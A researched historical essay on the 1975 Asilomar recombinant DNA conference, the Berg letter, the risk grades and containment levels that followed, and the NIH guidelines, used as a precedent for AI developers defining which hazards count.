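# The 1975 Asilomar conference as a precedent for letting AI developers define AI hazards

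## What happened at the 1975 Asilomar conference?

The Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA brought molecular biologists together from 24 to 27 February 1975 at a conference centre in Pacific Grove, California. Seven months earlier, some of the field's leading researchers had asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain genetic experiments until someone had worked out how dangerous they were. The participants at Asilomar voted to resume most of the work, provided that laboratories took steps to contain the altered organisms. The following year, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of the research, based binding rules on their recommendations.

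People have cited the meeting as a precedent ever since. *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* (Cernea Clark, 2025), an article on the fiftieth anniversary, lists gene editing and artificial intelligence among the technologies that have led people to ask whether they face another "Asilomar moment". The comparison with AI depends on the fact that in 1975 the scientists who did the experiments also decided which of their dangers counted. The companies that build the most capable AI models make a similar decision when they choose which dangerous abilities to test for.

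### The experiment Berg gave up

Recombinant DNA is DNA made in a laboratory by joining pieces from different organisms. Some enzymes cut DNA at particular places, and others help join the pieces. A single joined molecule is not much use, so researchers usually put it into a bacterium, which copies it. The standard choice is *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), and a common carrier is a plasmid, a small loop of DNA that copies itself separately from the bacterium's main DNA. If researchers splice a frog gene into a plasmid, put the plasmid into one *E. coli* cell, and keep the cell warm and fed, they will have billions of cells containing the frog gene by the next day.

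Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, wanted to know how genes work in mammals. His laboratory was attaching bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that can carry DNA into mammalian cells. His graduate student Janet Mertz proposed the reverse, putting the virus's genes into the bacterium *E. coli*. According to Distillations' *Science, Interrupted* (2025), a documentary podcast built on interviews and the conference tapes, Mertz described the plan in June 1971 during a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, and it alarmed one of her instructors, the young virologist Robert Pollack.

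Pollack was worried because SV40 causes cancer in hamster cells, and nobody could rule out that it did the same in people. Careful researchers could keep a tumour virus in a dish, but *E. coli* lives in the human gut, and bacteria carrying the virus's genes might multiply in a person and pass from one person to the next. Pollack telephoned Berg, who was at first outraged. Berg then consulted friends and colleagues, could not convince himself that the risk was zero, and dropped the experiment before the end of the year. He later explained that he would have accepted the risk for himself, but doubted that he had the right to accept it for the people who worked around him.

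Pollack worried about more than infection. *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?* (Pollack and Cobb, 2022) prints part of a letter that he and his colleague Joseph Sambrook drafted that June for *Science* and *Nature* but never sent, because they feared reprisals from James Watson, who ran Cold Spring Harbor. The draft covered cloning, in vitro fertilisation and gene therapy as well as viruses in bacteria, and the two men wanted scientists to ask of each experiment whether anyone needed to do it. Broader concerns also came up that summer at Erice in Sicily, where Berg lectured on his research. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, a history of the European side of the affair, describes an evening session at which about eighty people drank beer and argued about genetic engineering until midnight. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb,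 2025), drawing on an earlier book by John Lear, reports that the students wanted to talk about human engineering and the control of behaviour, while Berg would have preferred to talk about health hazards.

In 1971, people were asking at least two questions. One was whether scientists should do certain kinds of work at all. The other was whether an altered microbe might make somebody ill. Choosing to focus on the second is an act of *hazard definition*, which means deciding which possible harms count as risks that someone must manage, and how to grade them. Nobody formally made that decision in 1971, but Berg preferred the second question, and it became the one that the committee and conference he later chaired took up.

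### The Berg letter

For two years, little of this reached the public or even most biologists. An easier technique changed that. By the summer of 1973, Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, had built a plasmid that carried genes for resistance to the antibiotic tetracycline, put it into *E. coli*, and found that the bacteria copied the genes and used them. Boyer described the work in June at the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids, an annual specialist meeting in New Hampshire. Several younger participants were alarmed. The biochemist Maxine Singer arranged a brief debate at the meeting, and she and her co-organiser, Dieter Söll, wrote to the US National Academy of Sciences to warn that such molecules might be hazardous to laboratory workers and the public. *Science* printed their letter that year.

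The academy's president, Philip Handler, asked Berg for advice. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* recounts that in April 1974 Berg gathered a small group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, including Watson and the virologist David Baltimore. By then requests for the Cohen–Boyer plasmid were coming in daily. Berg told the Asilomar audience that some callers had a "horror experiment" in mind and that, when he questioned them, he found they hadn't thought about the danger.

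The group's answer was a public letter, which *Science* carried on 26 July 1974. Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to join them in voluntarily deferring two types of experiment:

- making new plasmids that could give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxin genes which those bacteria do not already carry, or combinations of resistance that do not exist in nature;
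- linking DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

The second type generalizes Mertz's experiment. The eleven signers, who included Cohen and Boyer, also urged researchers to weigh carefully any plan to join animal DNA to bacterial DNA, but did not ask them to stop such work. They asked the director of the NIH to consider setting up a committee to study the hazards and write guidelines, and called for an international meeting of scientists early in 1975.

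The signers of the Berg letter acknowledged that their concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause would mean giving up some worthwhile science. The pause became known as a "moratorium", a word that does not appear in the letter and came from the debates over atomic weapons. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* describes the pause as the first that scientists in any discipline had voluntarily adopted on experiments in a new field. In an interview with Distillations, the zoologist and historian Matthew Cobb said it could work because the field was small and the signers knew practically everyone in it.

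An arrangement like this one, in which the people who do the work write the rules for it, is usually called *self-governance*, whether or not a public body later adopts the rules. The pause was a fairly pure case, since nobody could punish a laboratory that ignored it, but what followed was less so. Between the letter and the conference, the NIH created the committee that the signers had asked for, the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC), and in Britain an official working party reported to Parliament in January 1975. The biologists who travelled to Asilomar therefore knew that public bodies were already working on rules, and they produced a draft before those bodies did.

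### Four days in February

The National Academy of Sciences sponsored the conference, with money from the National Cancer Institute (part of the NIH) and the National Science Foundation. Berg chaired the organising committee. Its other working members were Baltimore, Singer, Richard Roblin of Harvard Medical School and Sydney Brenner of the Medical Research Council in Cambridge, England. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA* lists 155 participants: 83 from American research, government and industrial institutions, 51 from comparable institutions abroad, and 21 journalists. Baltimore gave slightly different figures at the opening session, where he said there were about 86 American and 53 foreign scientists, from some 16 countries, and 16 reporters.

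Attendance was by invitation only. According to the organisers' report, the invitees were people chosen by the session chairs, people doing or planning recombinant DNA work, and experts with special knowledge of the hazards. Cobb thinks the list was in practice largely Berg's personal choice, and notes that historians have yet to study how he made it. Working groups of four to six specialists had met beforehand to choose the speakers and draft papers with proposals, so the people who knew each kind of experiment best were the first to outline its hazards.

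Baltimore opened the conference on Monday by taking biological weapons off the agenda. He asked the speakers to address one another as scientists and not to talk down to any laymen present. They did, and spent Monday and part of Tuesday largely on research results. Alexander Capron, a law professor who attended, remembered participants queuing at the only payphone after each session to call their laboratories and get new experiments started. On Tuesday the microbiologist Stanley Falkow pointed out that most speakers had so far avoided the subject of the meeting. Berg asked for reactions on the hazards and got few.

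The mood improved when the talk turned to engineering. Brenner wanted bacteria so weak that any that escaped the laboratory would almost certainly die at once. This approach is called biological containment, whereas physical containment relies on equipment, sealed rooms and careful procedure. Biological containment appealed to the audience because it turned an awkward question about what to forbid into a genetics problem, which they knew how to solve. Cohen was less enthusiastic. He complained that the discussion had the tone of "let's wait for the Messiah", since no such bacterium yet existed.

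By Wednesday the participants were arguing about whether to have rules at all. Watson had signed the Berg letter but now wanted no regulation. The science reporter Victor McElheny later summarised Watson's position as a refusal to be put out of business by rules about risks nobody could quantify. Singer asked Watson in open session what had changed since July; the tapes contain no reply. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate like Watson, also opposed a declaration. That evening a panel of lawyers told the scientists that academic freedom would not protect them if their work injured somebody, and that they and their universities could face ruinous lawsuits. The organisers then drafted a statement overnight.

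On Thursday the participants had until about noon, when the centre needed the room. They went through the draft section by section, amended it, and voted on each proposition by a show of hands. According to Cobb, who draws on the historian Susan Wright's study of the tapes, the sharpest exchange was about experiments that some participants wanted to rule out under any circumstances. Berg and Baltimore resisted. Berg then proposed a milder wording, that nobody should do a certain class of experiments with "the type of containment available today", and it passed with a few dissenters. Nearly everything else passed too, with a handful of people voting against for reasons Cobb calls obscure. Watson and Lederberg had been the most prominent opponents during the week, but they did not necessarily cast those votes.

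Sources give two explanations for why such a fractious meeting ended in near-unanimity. In the organisers' report, Berg and colleagues credit unscheduled workshops where participants designed safer bacteria and plasmids in their free time. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, gives the less flattering explanation that most participants saw a choice between reform and the status quo, and came round to reform because they feared that federal regulation would be harsher still. The two explanations may both be true. The organisers would have been unlikely to include the second in an official report to the academy, and it fits the effect that several witnesses attribute to the lawyers.

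The organisers wrote the final text after the meeting, revising the draft in light of the votes and written comments. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommends that most of the work go ahead, with containment matched as closely as possible to the estimated risk, and with stricter standards at the start than later experience might require. It sorts experiments into four grades, from minimal to high risk. It would still defer three kinds: cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of any culture that could make a harmful product. Putting tumour-virus DNA into *E. coli* is not among them, so the experiment Berg had abandoned in 1971 was now permissible in principle, given a suitably weakened host and a laboratory equipped for the third grade of risk.

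The fifth section of the overnight draft apparently dealt with how to monitor compliance, but the participants did not get to it. The organisers left it out of the published statement on the ground that it mainly suited American institutions, and put an outline of a monitoring scheme in an appendix to their report. The conference thus agreed on the hazards and the precautions they required, but did not decide who would check compliance.

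### Three accounts of the same meeting

About 300 people gathered at Asilomar in February 2025 for the conference's anniversary. According to Cernea Clark, the Rice University historian Luis Campos, a lead organiser of the gathering, told them that people remember the 1975 conference through three competing stories. In the first, the conference is a model of self-governance and ethical responsibility. In the second, it harmed scientists and their craft by casting needless doubt on their work and disrupting it. In the third, it was an elitist, exclusionary and self-serving attempt to subvert regulation and oversight.

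Each has support from people who were there or close to it. Berg, Singer and Baltimore held to something like the first for the rest of their careers. Some signers of the Berg letter came to support the second. Watson came to regard his signature as a mistake, Boyer later thought that everyone had "overreacted somewhat", and Cohen told Distillations that he and his colleagues had been raising concerns without any basis. For the third, critics can point to the guest list, the fear of federal rules, and the fact that Stanford had already applied for a patent on the Cohen–Boyer technique, which almost nobody in the chapel knew.

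The first and third stories give nearly the same account of events. In both, a small group of practitioners named the hazards and wrote the precautions before anybody else could. The stories differ over whether the practitioners should have done so. People who tell the second story make a biological objection, that the danger was never large enough to justify a pause. Fifty years without a recombinant DNA catastrophe supports their view, though the evidence is ambiguous because the precautions may have helped. That record has very little bearing on who should have taken part in the decisions.

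## How did the scientists turn a general worry into graded hazards?

In 1971 Pollack could tell Berg only that an experiment frightened him. Five years later, a biologist who wanted to put mouse DNA into *E. coli* could look up "other mammals" in a table and find the code P3 + EK2, which specified the kind of laboratory and bacterium the work required. Scientists got from that general worry to these grades through three documents: the Berg letter of July 1974, the summary statement of the 1975 conference, and the guidelines that NIH issued in June 1976. They had almost no data on the hazards when they wrote the letter and not much more when they wrote the guidelines, so they had to base most of the grades on something other than data.

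### From a list to a scale

The Berg letter raised a general worry but did not grade the hazards. Its signers knew that the *E. coli* in people's guts exchange genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease, so a new piece of DNA might spread widely, with unpredictable effects. Because of this worry, they asked colleagues to defer two types of experiment.

*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* urged only care with ordinary animal DNA. The reason for care was that many animal cells contain sequences that also occur in RNA tumour viruses, which can cause cancer. In 1974, then, a biologist could find that an experiment should be postponed, considered carefully, or carried out. The signers prescribed no equipment for any of these three groups.

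After the conference, the organisers replaced these instructions with the rule that containment should match the estimated risk. Berg and colleagues wrote that whatever scale of risks people agreed on should have a matching scale of containment. AI companies now use a similar rule in their safety frameworks, which tie stronger safeguards to more dangerous abilities.

The rule suited a divided meeting because participants did not have to agree that mouse DNA was dangerous, only that it was more likely to be dangerous than, for example, yeast DNA. But nobody can tell from a ranking alone how much protection is enough. Mouse DNA might rank above yeast DNA and still need only a clean bench, or both might need an airlock. Somebody has to match levels of risk to levels of protection, and in 1975 the scientists did this by judgement. The organisers admitted that estimating the risks would be "difficult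 and intuitive at first".

They described four grades:

| Grade in 1975 | Experiments it is meant for | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Researchers can assess the hazard accurately and expect it to be minimal | Laboratory coats, prompt disinfection, no eating, drinking or smoking |
| Low | The work makes a new kind of organism, but the available information suggests that the DNA will not much change how it lives, how much disease it causes or how doctors can treat it | As above, plus no pipetting by mouth, access for laboratory staff only, and safety cabinets for work that throws droplets into the air |
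| Moderate | The work may well produce something with a significant potential to cause disease or disrupt an ecosystem | As above, plus gloves, lower air pressure than outside the room, and hosts that multiply poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | The disease or disruption could be severe | Airlocks, showers and changes of clothing, treatment of air and waste, and rigorously tested weakened hosts |

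The middle column describes consequences. To use it directly, a biologist would have to know whether the altered bacterium could make people ill, which nobody knew. The organisers therefore also sorted experiments by the source of the foreign DNA, which anyone could check. The working groups that met before the conference had divided the subject into plasmids, animal viruses and the DNA of higher organisms, and the summary statement has nearly the same three headings.

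Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature counted as minimal risk. If the species did not normally exchange genes, the work was at least low risk, and it rose to moderate or high if the DNA came from a disease-causing organism or might make its new host more harmful. DNA from animal viruses and warm-blooded vertebrates needed moderate-risk containment and a weakened host. Researchers could work with DNA from frogs, fish, insects and simpler organisms in a low-risk laboratory, using the safest host available, unless the organism made something known to be dangerous, such as a toxin.

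### Sealed rooms and weakened bacteria

In 1975 the organisers made the choice of bacterium part of the upper grades. The RAC, the NIH committee that wrote the guidelines, later gave every experiment two numbers, one for the laboratory and one for the organism.

Physical containment, which rates the laboratory, runs from P1 to P4. A P1 laboratory is an ordinary one that the public can enter. Researchers there may draw up liquid by mouth through a cotton-plugged pipette, though the guidelines prefer a mechanical device. The P2 rules ban mouth pipetting and children under 12. In a P3 laboratory, air flows in from the corridor and researchers do all work with open containers inside ventilated cabinets. A P4 facility is a separate building or a completely isolated part of one, and everyone must shower before leaving.

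Singer (1977) points out in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* that laboratories had developed the specified equipment and procedures over many years of work with known pathogens. The number of levels was more arbitrary. The Center for Disease Control, the federal public health agency, listed 31 combinations of precautions in its safety manual. The RAC explains, in text reprinted in NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976), that it defined only four levels partly because nobody could assess the hazards accurately enough to justify a finer division.

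Some of the people NIH consulted doubted that the lower levels of physical containment would contain anything. *Summary of the Proposed Guidelines for Research on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, an NIH working document, sets their comments beside the draft text. Peter Barton Hutt, a lawyer, thought physical containment was too imprecise and too dependent on fallible people, and argued that wherever there was any potential risk, the protection had to be biological. Handler, of the National Academy of Sciences, asked whether P1 and P2 were really physical containment. His question was fair for P1, which amounts to good housekeeping in the laboratory.

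Biological containment levels apply to a host, the bacterium that receives the foreign DNA, together with a vector, the plasmid or virus that carries the DNA in. For *E. coli* the levels are EK1, EK2 and EK3, and all three are based on K12, a strain that laboratories had used for decades.

K12 with the usual plasmids counted as EK1. Some evidence supported this rating. When people and calves swallowed large doses of K12, it did not usually settle in a normal bowel. In another test, people swallowed up to a hundred billion particles of lambda, a virus that infects *E. coli* and can serve as a vector, and researchers found no infectious particles in their faeces. But K12 does pass through the gut alive, and on the way it might transfer its plasmid to gut bacteria. Antibiotics make that more likely because they disturb the normal flora, so under the draft guidelines, anyone taking them was to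 stay away from recombinant K12 until seven days after treatment ended.

For EK2, the RAC wanted no more than one cell in 100 million to preserve the foreign DNA under conditions that imitated nature, whether by surviving or by passing the DNA to a healthier cell. The draft suggests a test in which a researcher mixes three strains: the weakened host with a marked plasmid, a second strain carrying another plasmid that helps DNA move between cells, and a robust strain that could receive it. The mixture grows without two nutrients that the weakened host cannot make. The researcher then counts, over time, how many cells of any of the three strains carry the marker. An EK3 system was an EK2 system that had also passed tests in animals, including humans or other primates, and in other relevant environments.

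By January 1977, according to Singer, NIH had certified one bacterium as an EK2 host for plasmids, a K12 derivative called chi-1776, which researchers could use with either of two plasmids. It had also certified one modified form of lambda. Nobody had yet submitted an EK3 system. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama, who built chi-1776, was also a member of the RAC. His strain needs diaminopimelic acid for its cell wall but cannot make it, and the compound is hard to find outside a laboratory. Bile salts also kill the strain.

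The draft assumes that somebody who accidentally swallowed bacteria would take in a few hundred or a few thousand. If one EK2 cell in 100 million can keep the foreign DNA going, the chance that any of a thousand swallowed cells would do so is about one in 100,000. But ten litres of dense culture contain something like ten trillion cells, and at the same rate about 100,000 of them could perpetuate the DNA.

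The survival rate was a real measurement, and the best one in the scheme. *Summary of the Proposed Guidelines for Research on Recombinant DNA Molecules* says the committee chose the threshold of one in 100 million because it was "a realistic measurable entity". That is a sensible reason for a testing standard, but it is unrelated to how many escaped bacteria it would take to harm anyone. The threshold was far stricter than necessary for a harmless gene and might have been too lax for a sufficiently dangerous one.

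Scientists also disagreed about whether to use *E. coli* at all. The biologist Robert Sinsheimer wanted researchers to use microbes that do not live in people or other animals. Berg replied that biologists knew the metabolism and genetics of *E. coli* so well that it was the most likely candidate for a really safe host, and that anybody could invent an equally catastrophic story about some other organism. The guidelines permitted *E. coli* for the time being but urged scientists to develop alternatives. Berg's argument was reasonable, though also convenient for a field that had built its methods around *E. coli*.

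Sinsheimer's deeper objection was that the draft guidelines paid too little attention to what the new combinations of genes might do, and he stressed that nobody could call them back. A country could stop making the pesticide DDT, but an organism that had established itself would go on reproducing. Baltimore, commenting on the same draft, defined the hazard as the possibility that artificially joined DNA would escape from the laboratory and spread in the population. Containment is the obvious remedy for that hazard, and he thought the guidelines appropriate to meet it. The two men disagreed about what the grades should measure, and neither had data that could settle the matter.

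### What the estimates rested on

The levels of containment were specific, but deciding which level each kind of DNA needed was harder. Berg and colleagues conceded that little was known about whether laboratory bacteria survive in the outside world, and even less about whether foreign DNA would help or hinder them. They added that molecular biologists do not generally do experiments on such questions and would need help from specialists in infection and microbial ecology, so most of the people assigning the grades could not check them.

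The scientists relied on a few general assumptions, the most important of which was that DNA is more dangerous the more closely its source is related to humans. In 1975 the organisers gave one reason for this, that warm-blooded vertebrates were more likely than other organisms to carry hidden viruses that could infect people. The 1976 guidelines turned the assumption into graded containment requirements. Random DNA fragments from plants or simple organisms such as yeast generally needed P2 and EK1. Fragments from cold-blooded vertebrates needed P2 and EK2, and those from birds and most mammals needed P3 and EK2. Fragments from primates had the strictest requirement, either P3 and EK3 or P4 and EK2.

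NIH gave further reasons in its environmental statement. DNA molecules with similar sequences are more likely to recombine, and monkey DNA shares more sequences with human DNA than fish DNA does. If a virus carried a foreign gene into an animal's cells, the gene would probably be more likely to work there if it came from a related species. These reasons were respectable biology, but they did not include an experiment comparing the harm done by bacteria carrying monkey DNA with the harm done by bacteria carrying fish DNA.

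For bacterial DNA, closeness had the opposite effect. DNA from a species that already exchanged genes with *E. coli* in nature got a lower grade, on the argument that the combination had probably occurred before. The two assumptions are compatible, since one concerns the person who might fall ill and the other whether the organism is new. But a biologist had to know which kind of similarity mattered in a given case, as there was no formula for deciding.

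The committee also treated ignorance as a hazard. It graded shotgun experiments as more hazardous than work with a single purified fragment. In a shotgun experiment, a researcher breaks up all of an organism's DNA and clones the pieces at random, without knowing what most of them do. Cells from embryos got a lower grade than adult tissue in some cases, because they were less likely to have picked up viruses. The draft also required researchers to breed insects in the laboratory for at least ten generations before using their DNA, unless the species counted as hazardous in its own right.

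Some of the available evidence suggested that the risks were low. Bacteria that had received genes from complex organisms had generally not used them accurately, although one experiment with yeast DNA hinted that they sometimes could. NIH also expected bacteria carrying foreign DNA to grow more slowly and die out. As an example, it assumed a population in which 90 per cent of the cells carried foreign DNA and grew 10 per cent more slowly than the natural kind. It calculated that the altered cells would fall to one in a million within 207 generations, or about eight days for a bacterium that divides every hour. This result depends on the assumed 10 per cent, and NIH acknowledged that a gene for antibiotic resistance could give the altered bacterium an advantage.

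There was already evidence of how SV40, the virus in Berg's abandoned experiment, affected people. Singer recounts that it contaminated early batches of the Salk polio vaccine, that doctors unknowingly injected millions of people with it in the mid-1950s, and that by 1977 there was no sign of related illness among them. The National Cancer Institute classed SV40 as a low-risk tumour virus, and researchers handled it in conditions equivalent to P2. Yet to clone SV40 DNA in *E. coli*, a researcher needed either P4 and EK2, or P3 and an EK3 host, which did not exist. The spliced fragment therefore required far stricter handling than the whole virus. This difference came from the original worry that bacteria might give the virus's genes a new way into the body, which is a defensible reason, but nobody had measured that risk.

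In the introduction to the guidelines, the RAC admitted that, without firm experimental data, the hazards could be "guessed at, speculated about, or voted upon". A subcommittee under David Hogness, who had signed the Berg letter, wrote a first draft, which the full committee revised at Woods Hole in July 1975. Critics sent letters, most of them complaining that the rules were too lax, and a second subcommittee, under Elizabeth Kutter, produced another version. In December the members met at La Jolla, with all three texts laid out line by line, and voted on which version of each item to adopt.

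A group's vote on a risk depends heavily on where it places the burden of proof. The philosopher Daniel Callahan told NIH that scientists had no moral obligation to do this research but did have one to do no harm, so the benefit of the doubt should go to the "worriers". He nevertheless found the draft reasonable and prudent. It favoured caution, as he did, by setting containment high at the start and allowing reductions only when the assessed risk or the methods had changed. Researchers could measure how many cells survived, how pure a fragment was and which way the air flowed in a laboratory, but they had to judge how dangerous each kind of DNA was, how large a margin of safety to add and when to stop adding. The tables combined these measurements and judgements in the same codes.

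### Mouse DNA under four sets of rules

Suppose a researcher wants to break up mouse DNA, join the random pieces to plasmids and grow them in *E. coli*. What the rules required for this same experiment changed several times.

| Rules | How they classed the experiment | Containment |
|---|---|---|
| Berg letter, 1974 | Outside the two deferred types; researchers should weigh it carefully | None specified |
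| Summary statement, 1975 | Moderate risk, as DNA from a warm-blooded vertebrate | Moderate-risk laboratory, with a host and vector shown to grow poorly outside it |
| NIH guidelines, 1976 | Shotgun experiment with DNA from a mammal other than a primate | P3 + EK2 |
| NIH guidelines after the later relaxations | Exempt in most cases if the host is K12 | Lowest level, recommended only |

In 1974, a researcher who obeyed the Berg letter could have started an experiment with mouse DNA after some thought. In 1975 the experiment had formal approval, but only with a weakened host bacterium, and Berg and colleagues expected such hosts to become available "in the near future". Cohen's joke about waiting for the Messiah applied to this researcher. The conference had lifted the pause, but its permission was of little use for mouse DNA until somebody produced the bacterium.

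The 1976 guidelines set nearly the same requirements for mouse DNA as the 1975 statement, but noticeably stricter ones for monkey DNA. In 1975 the organisers had singled out primate DNA for particular concern but had put it in the same moderate grade as DNA from other warm-blooded vertebrates. Under the 1976 rules it needed P4 and EK2, or P3 and EK3. Since nobody had an EK3 host, researchers had to find one of the few P4 facilities in the country. DNA from uncontaminated primate embryo tissue was an exception and needed only P3 and EK2.

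Researchers could also qualify for a lower level of containment. If our biologist purified the mouse fragment to at least 99 per cent before joining it to the plasmid, and had evidence that it contained no harmful genes, the requirement fell by one step, either to P2 and EK2 or to P3 and EK1. A clone from a shotgun experiment could drop to P2 and EK1 after rigorous tests showed it was harmless. As the conference organisers had hoped, these rules relaxed containment as researchers learned more.

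NIH made a major revision in December 1978 and then frequent smaller ones, as tests of the risks produced results. It eventually exempted most cloning of this kind in K12. An experiment with mouse DNA that had required a special bacterium and a specially ventilated room became routine work for an ordinary laboratory, though neither the DNA nor the basic method had changed.

### The experiments that scientists were to leave alone

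The 1975 statement deferred work with dangerous pathogens, with toxin genes, and with more than ten litres of any culture that could make a harmful product, because Berg and colleagues thought no available containment was good enough. The dangerous pathogens were those in Classes III, IV and V of a US government classification that ran from I (least hazardous) to V (most hazardous). Singer gives *Brucella*, a bacterium that causes fever in people and livestock, as an example of Class III, and smallpox and Lassa virus as examples of Class IV. US law kept Class V organisms out of the country. *Salmonella* and the measles virus were in Class II, so the deferral did not cover them.

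The RAC kept these prohibitions with some changes, and its reasoning departs from the matching rule. Singer writes that one could argue that P4 and a high level of biological containment would together essentially hold such organisms. The committee forbade the experiments anyway because of how much harm might follow if containment failed. For most work it considered both the likelihood and severity of an accident, but here the potential severity was enough to justify a ban.

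NIH's list also included certain tumour viruses, plant diseases that might become more virulent or spread to new species, and any deliberate release of an organism containing recombinant DNA. NIH narrowed the ban on toxin genes to very potent toxins, such as botulinum and diphtheria toxins and snake and insect venoms. It also allowed the RAC to make exceptions to the ten-litre limit for work of direct benefit to society.

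Antibiotic resistance shows how unsettled some of these decisions were. The Berg letter had put new resistance plasmids first among the experiments to defer. In 1975 the organisers allowed researchers to extend the resistance of established human pathogens under moderate- or high-risk containment. In 1976 NIH forbade the transfer of resistance to microbes not known to acquire it naturally, if this could compromise the use of a drug in medicine or farming. The ethicist LeRoy Walters had told NIH that this was the least clear prohibition in the draft. Britain's guidelines were similar to NIH's in most respects but prohibited no experiment outright.

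### Rules attached to money

The summary statement relied on scientists to follow it voluntarily, but NIH could give it some force because it funded the research. At its first meeting, held in San Francisco immediately after the conference, the RAC proposed that NIH use the Asilomar recommendations until the committee had written something more specific. NIH agreed. On 23 June 1976, NIH (1976) announced that the new guidelines would apply to its own laboratories, grantees and contractors from that day. It described them as stricter than the Asilomar recommendations and planned to send them to about 25,000 grantees and contractors. Researchers who had already made clones under the Asilomar recommendations could petition for special consideration if the new rules required more.

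A scientist applying for a grant had to estimate the experiment's hazard and state what containment it would use. The university's biohazard committee certified that the facilities existed and met the requirements. An NIH study section, a panel of scientists who normally judge whether a project deserves money, then made its own assessment of the hazard. If the applicant and the panel could not agree, the question went to the RAC or to a new NIH office for recombinant DNA.

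This was more than voluntary restraint, because a public agency backed it. But the process still began with the person who wanted to do the experiment, and Singer says explicitly that this person had the main responsibility for following the guidelines. Most of the people who checked the estimate were other scientists. NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, retained RAC members from the disciplines doing the work because he thought the guidelines needed their expertise.

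Congressional Research Service (1982), a report from the US Congress's research staff, notes that the original guidelines bound only work that NIH supported and never had the status of law. A committee of federal agencies later persuaded its members to adopt the guidelines for the research they funded. By January 1977, the National Science Foundation, the Department of Defense, NASA and the federal energy research agency had said they would apply the guidelines to their own grantees.

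A company that paid for its own experiments did not have to follow the NIH guidelines. Singer expected widespread voluntary compliance from private laboratories while officials looked for a way to extend the requirements to them. This gap mattered more than it would have two years earlier. Yi (2025) recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that Boyer's efforts to commercialise gene cloning led to the founding of the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, the year NIH issued the guidelines.

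## Which questions were kept off the agenda, and was that justified?

The risk grades of 1975 and 1976 dealt almost entirely with altered organisms escaping from a laboratory and making people ill or upsetting an ecosystem. The participants at Asilomar had some reason to discuss three other subjects: governments might use recombinant DNA to make weapons, doctors or states might use it to alter human beings, and somebody was going to profit from it. Baltimore excluded weapons and human genetics in his opening remarks. He does not seem to have excluded profit, but the few people who knew about Stanford's patent application did not mention it.

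### Biological weapons

The proposal to deal with weapons came from the organisers' own specialists. The working group on plasmids included the microbiologist Richard Novick, who campaigned against biological weapons. According to Cobb, the group ended its paper with a statement that it wanted the conference to adopt. Its members thought that "perhaps the greatest potential for biohazards" lay in military applications, and they wanted an international treaty, as soon as possible, to ban building altered microbes for any military purpose.

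Baltimore was apparently responding to that paper when he opened the meeting. He called the military use of recombinant DNA very serious and said it was possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare, but then told the audience that "this meeting is not designed to deal with that question". The organisers therefore left military use out deliberately, even though they agreed that it was grave and knew that their plasmid experts put it above other hazards. People can argue about whether that was wise.

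The subject came up again on the last morning, during the argument over experiments that nobody should ever do. In Wright's reconstruction from the tapes, somebody asked what had happened to the plasmid group's statement. Baltimore replied that leaving it out had been "a conscious decision". He said the participants were split over whether the question was philosophical or practical, and some had told the organisers at length that it concerned the right to free inquiry.

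Berg tried to rephrase the group's statement in milder terms, referring to the containment "available today", and very little of the original survived. Novick's group had objected to the purpose of the experiments, but Berg's version was about containment and left open whether the same experiments might become acceptable in a better laboratory. Better containment doesn't answer an objection to weapons, because the people making a weapon also want to keep it contained until somebody decides to release it.

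Soon after the conference, Baltimore remarked at another meeting that an international treaty would be a good idea. Someone from the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency then phoned to tell him that the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already covered the development of new weapons. The convention took effect on 26 March 1975, a month after the conference ended (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). Cobb suggests that weapons stayed off the agenda because the convention had apparently dealt with them. That may have been true for some participants, but Baltimore, who announced the exclusion, does not seem to have known how far the convention went.

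The Biological Weapons Convention had not ended work on biological weapons. Before the Asilomar conference began, the Soviet Union had launched FERMENT, a secret programme that used recombinant DNA to develop them. Cobb writes that members of the Soviet delegation at Asilomar were involved in the weapons work, which continued long after the conference. *Read an excerpt from Annie Jacobsen's Biological War* (Jacobsen, 2026) describes a secret meeting in November 1989 at Obolensk, south of Moscow, where scientists and military officers discussed genetically modified weapons meant to kill millions of Americans.

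Leaving biological weapons off the Asilomar agenda probably made little difference to the weapons themselves. The Soviet government pursued them despite having signed a treaty banning them, so a paragraph in the conference's statement is unlikely to have stopped it. But the exclusion did mean that the scientists' list of hazards left out a dangerous use that a government was already pursuing.

### The genetic alteration of human beings

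A few years before Asilomar, people's main worry about the new biology had been that it would be used to alter human heredity. Brandt (2025), in *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, traces the argument to the 1960s, when prominent geneticists openly recommended breeding better humans and the cloning of frogs led journalists to think about cloning people. In November 1969 James Shapiro and Jonathan Beckwith of Harvard isolated a single bacterial gene and used the occasion to warn the public about the manipulation of human heredity.

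By 1971 scientists were debating control of research in *Science* and before Congress. Leon Kass, who worked for the National Academy of Sciences, which later sponsored the conference, argued there for political control of research. He thought the only open questions were what kind of control, when, by whom and for what purpose. Watson, who in 1975 wanted no rules at all, told a congressional panel that human cloning was "far too important to be left solely" to scientists and doctors, and called the opposite view laissez-faire nonsense. Other scientists thought the discussion was premature. Philip Abelson, the editor of *Science*, complained that it disturbed the public for no reason and could lead to harmful restrictions on research.

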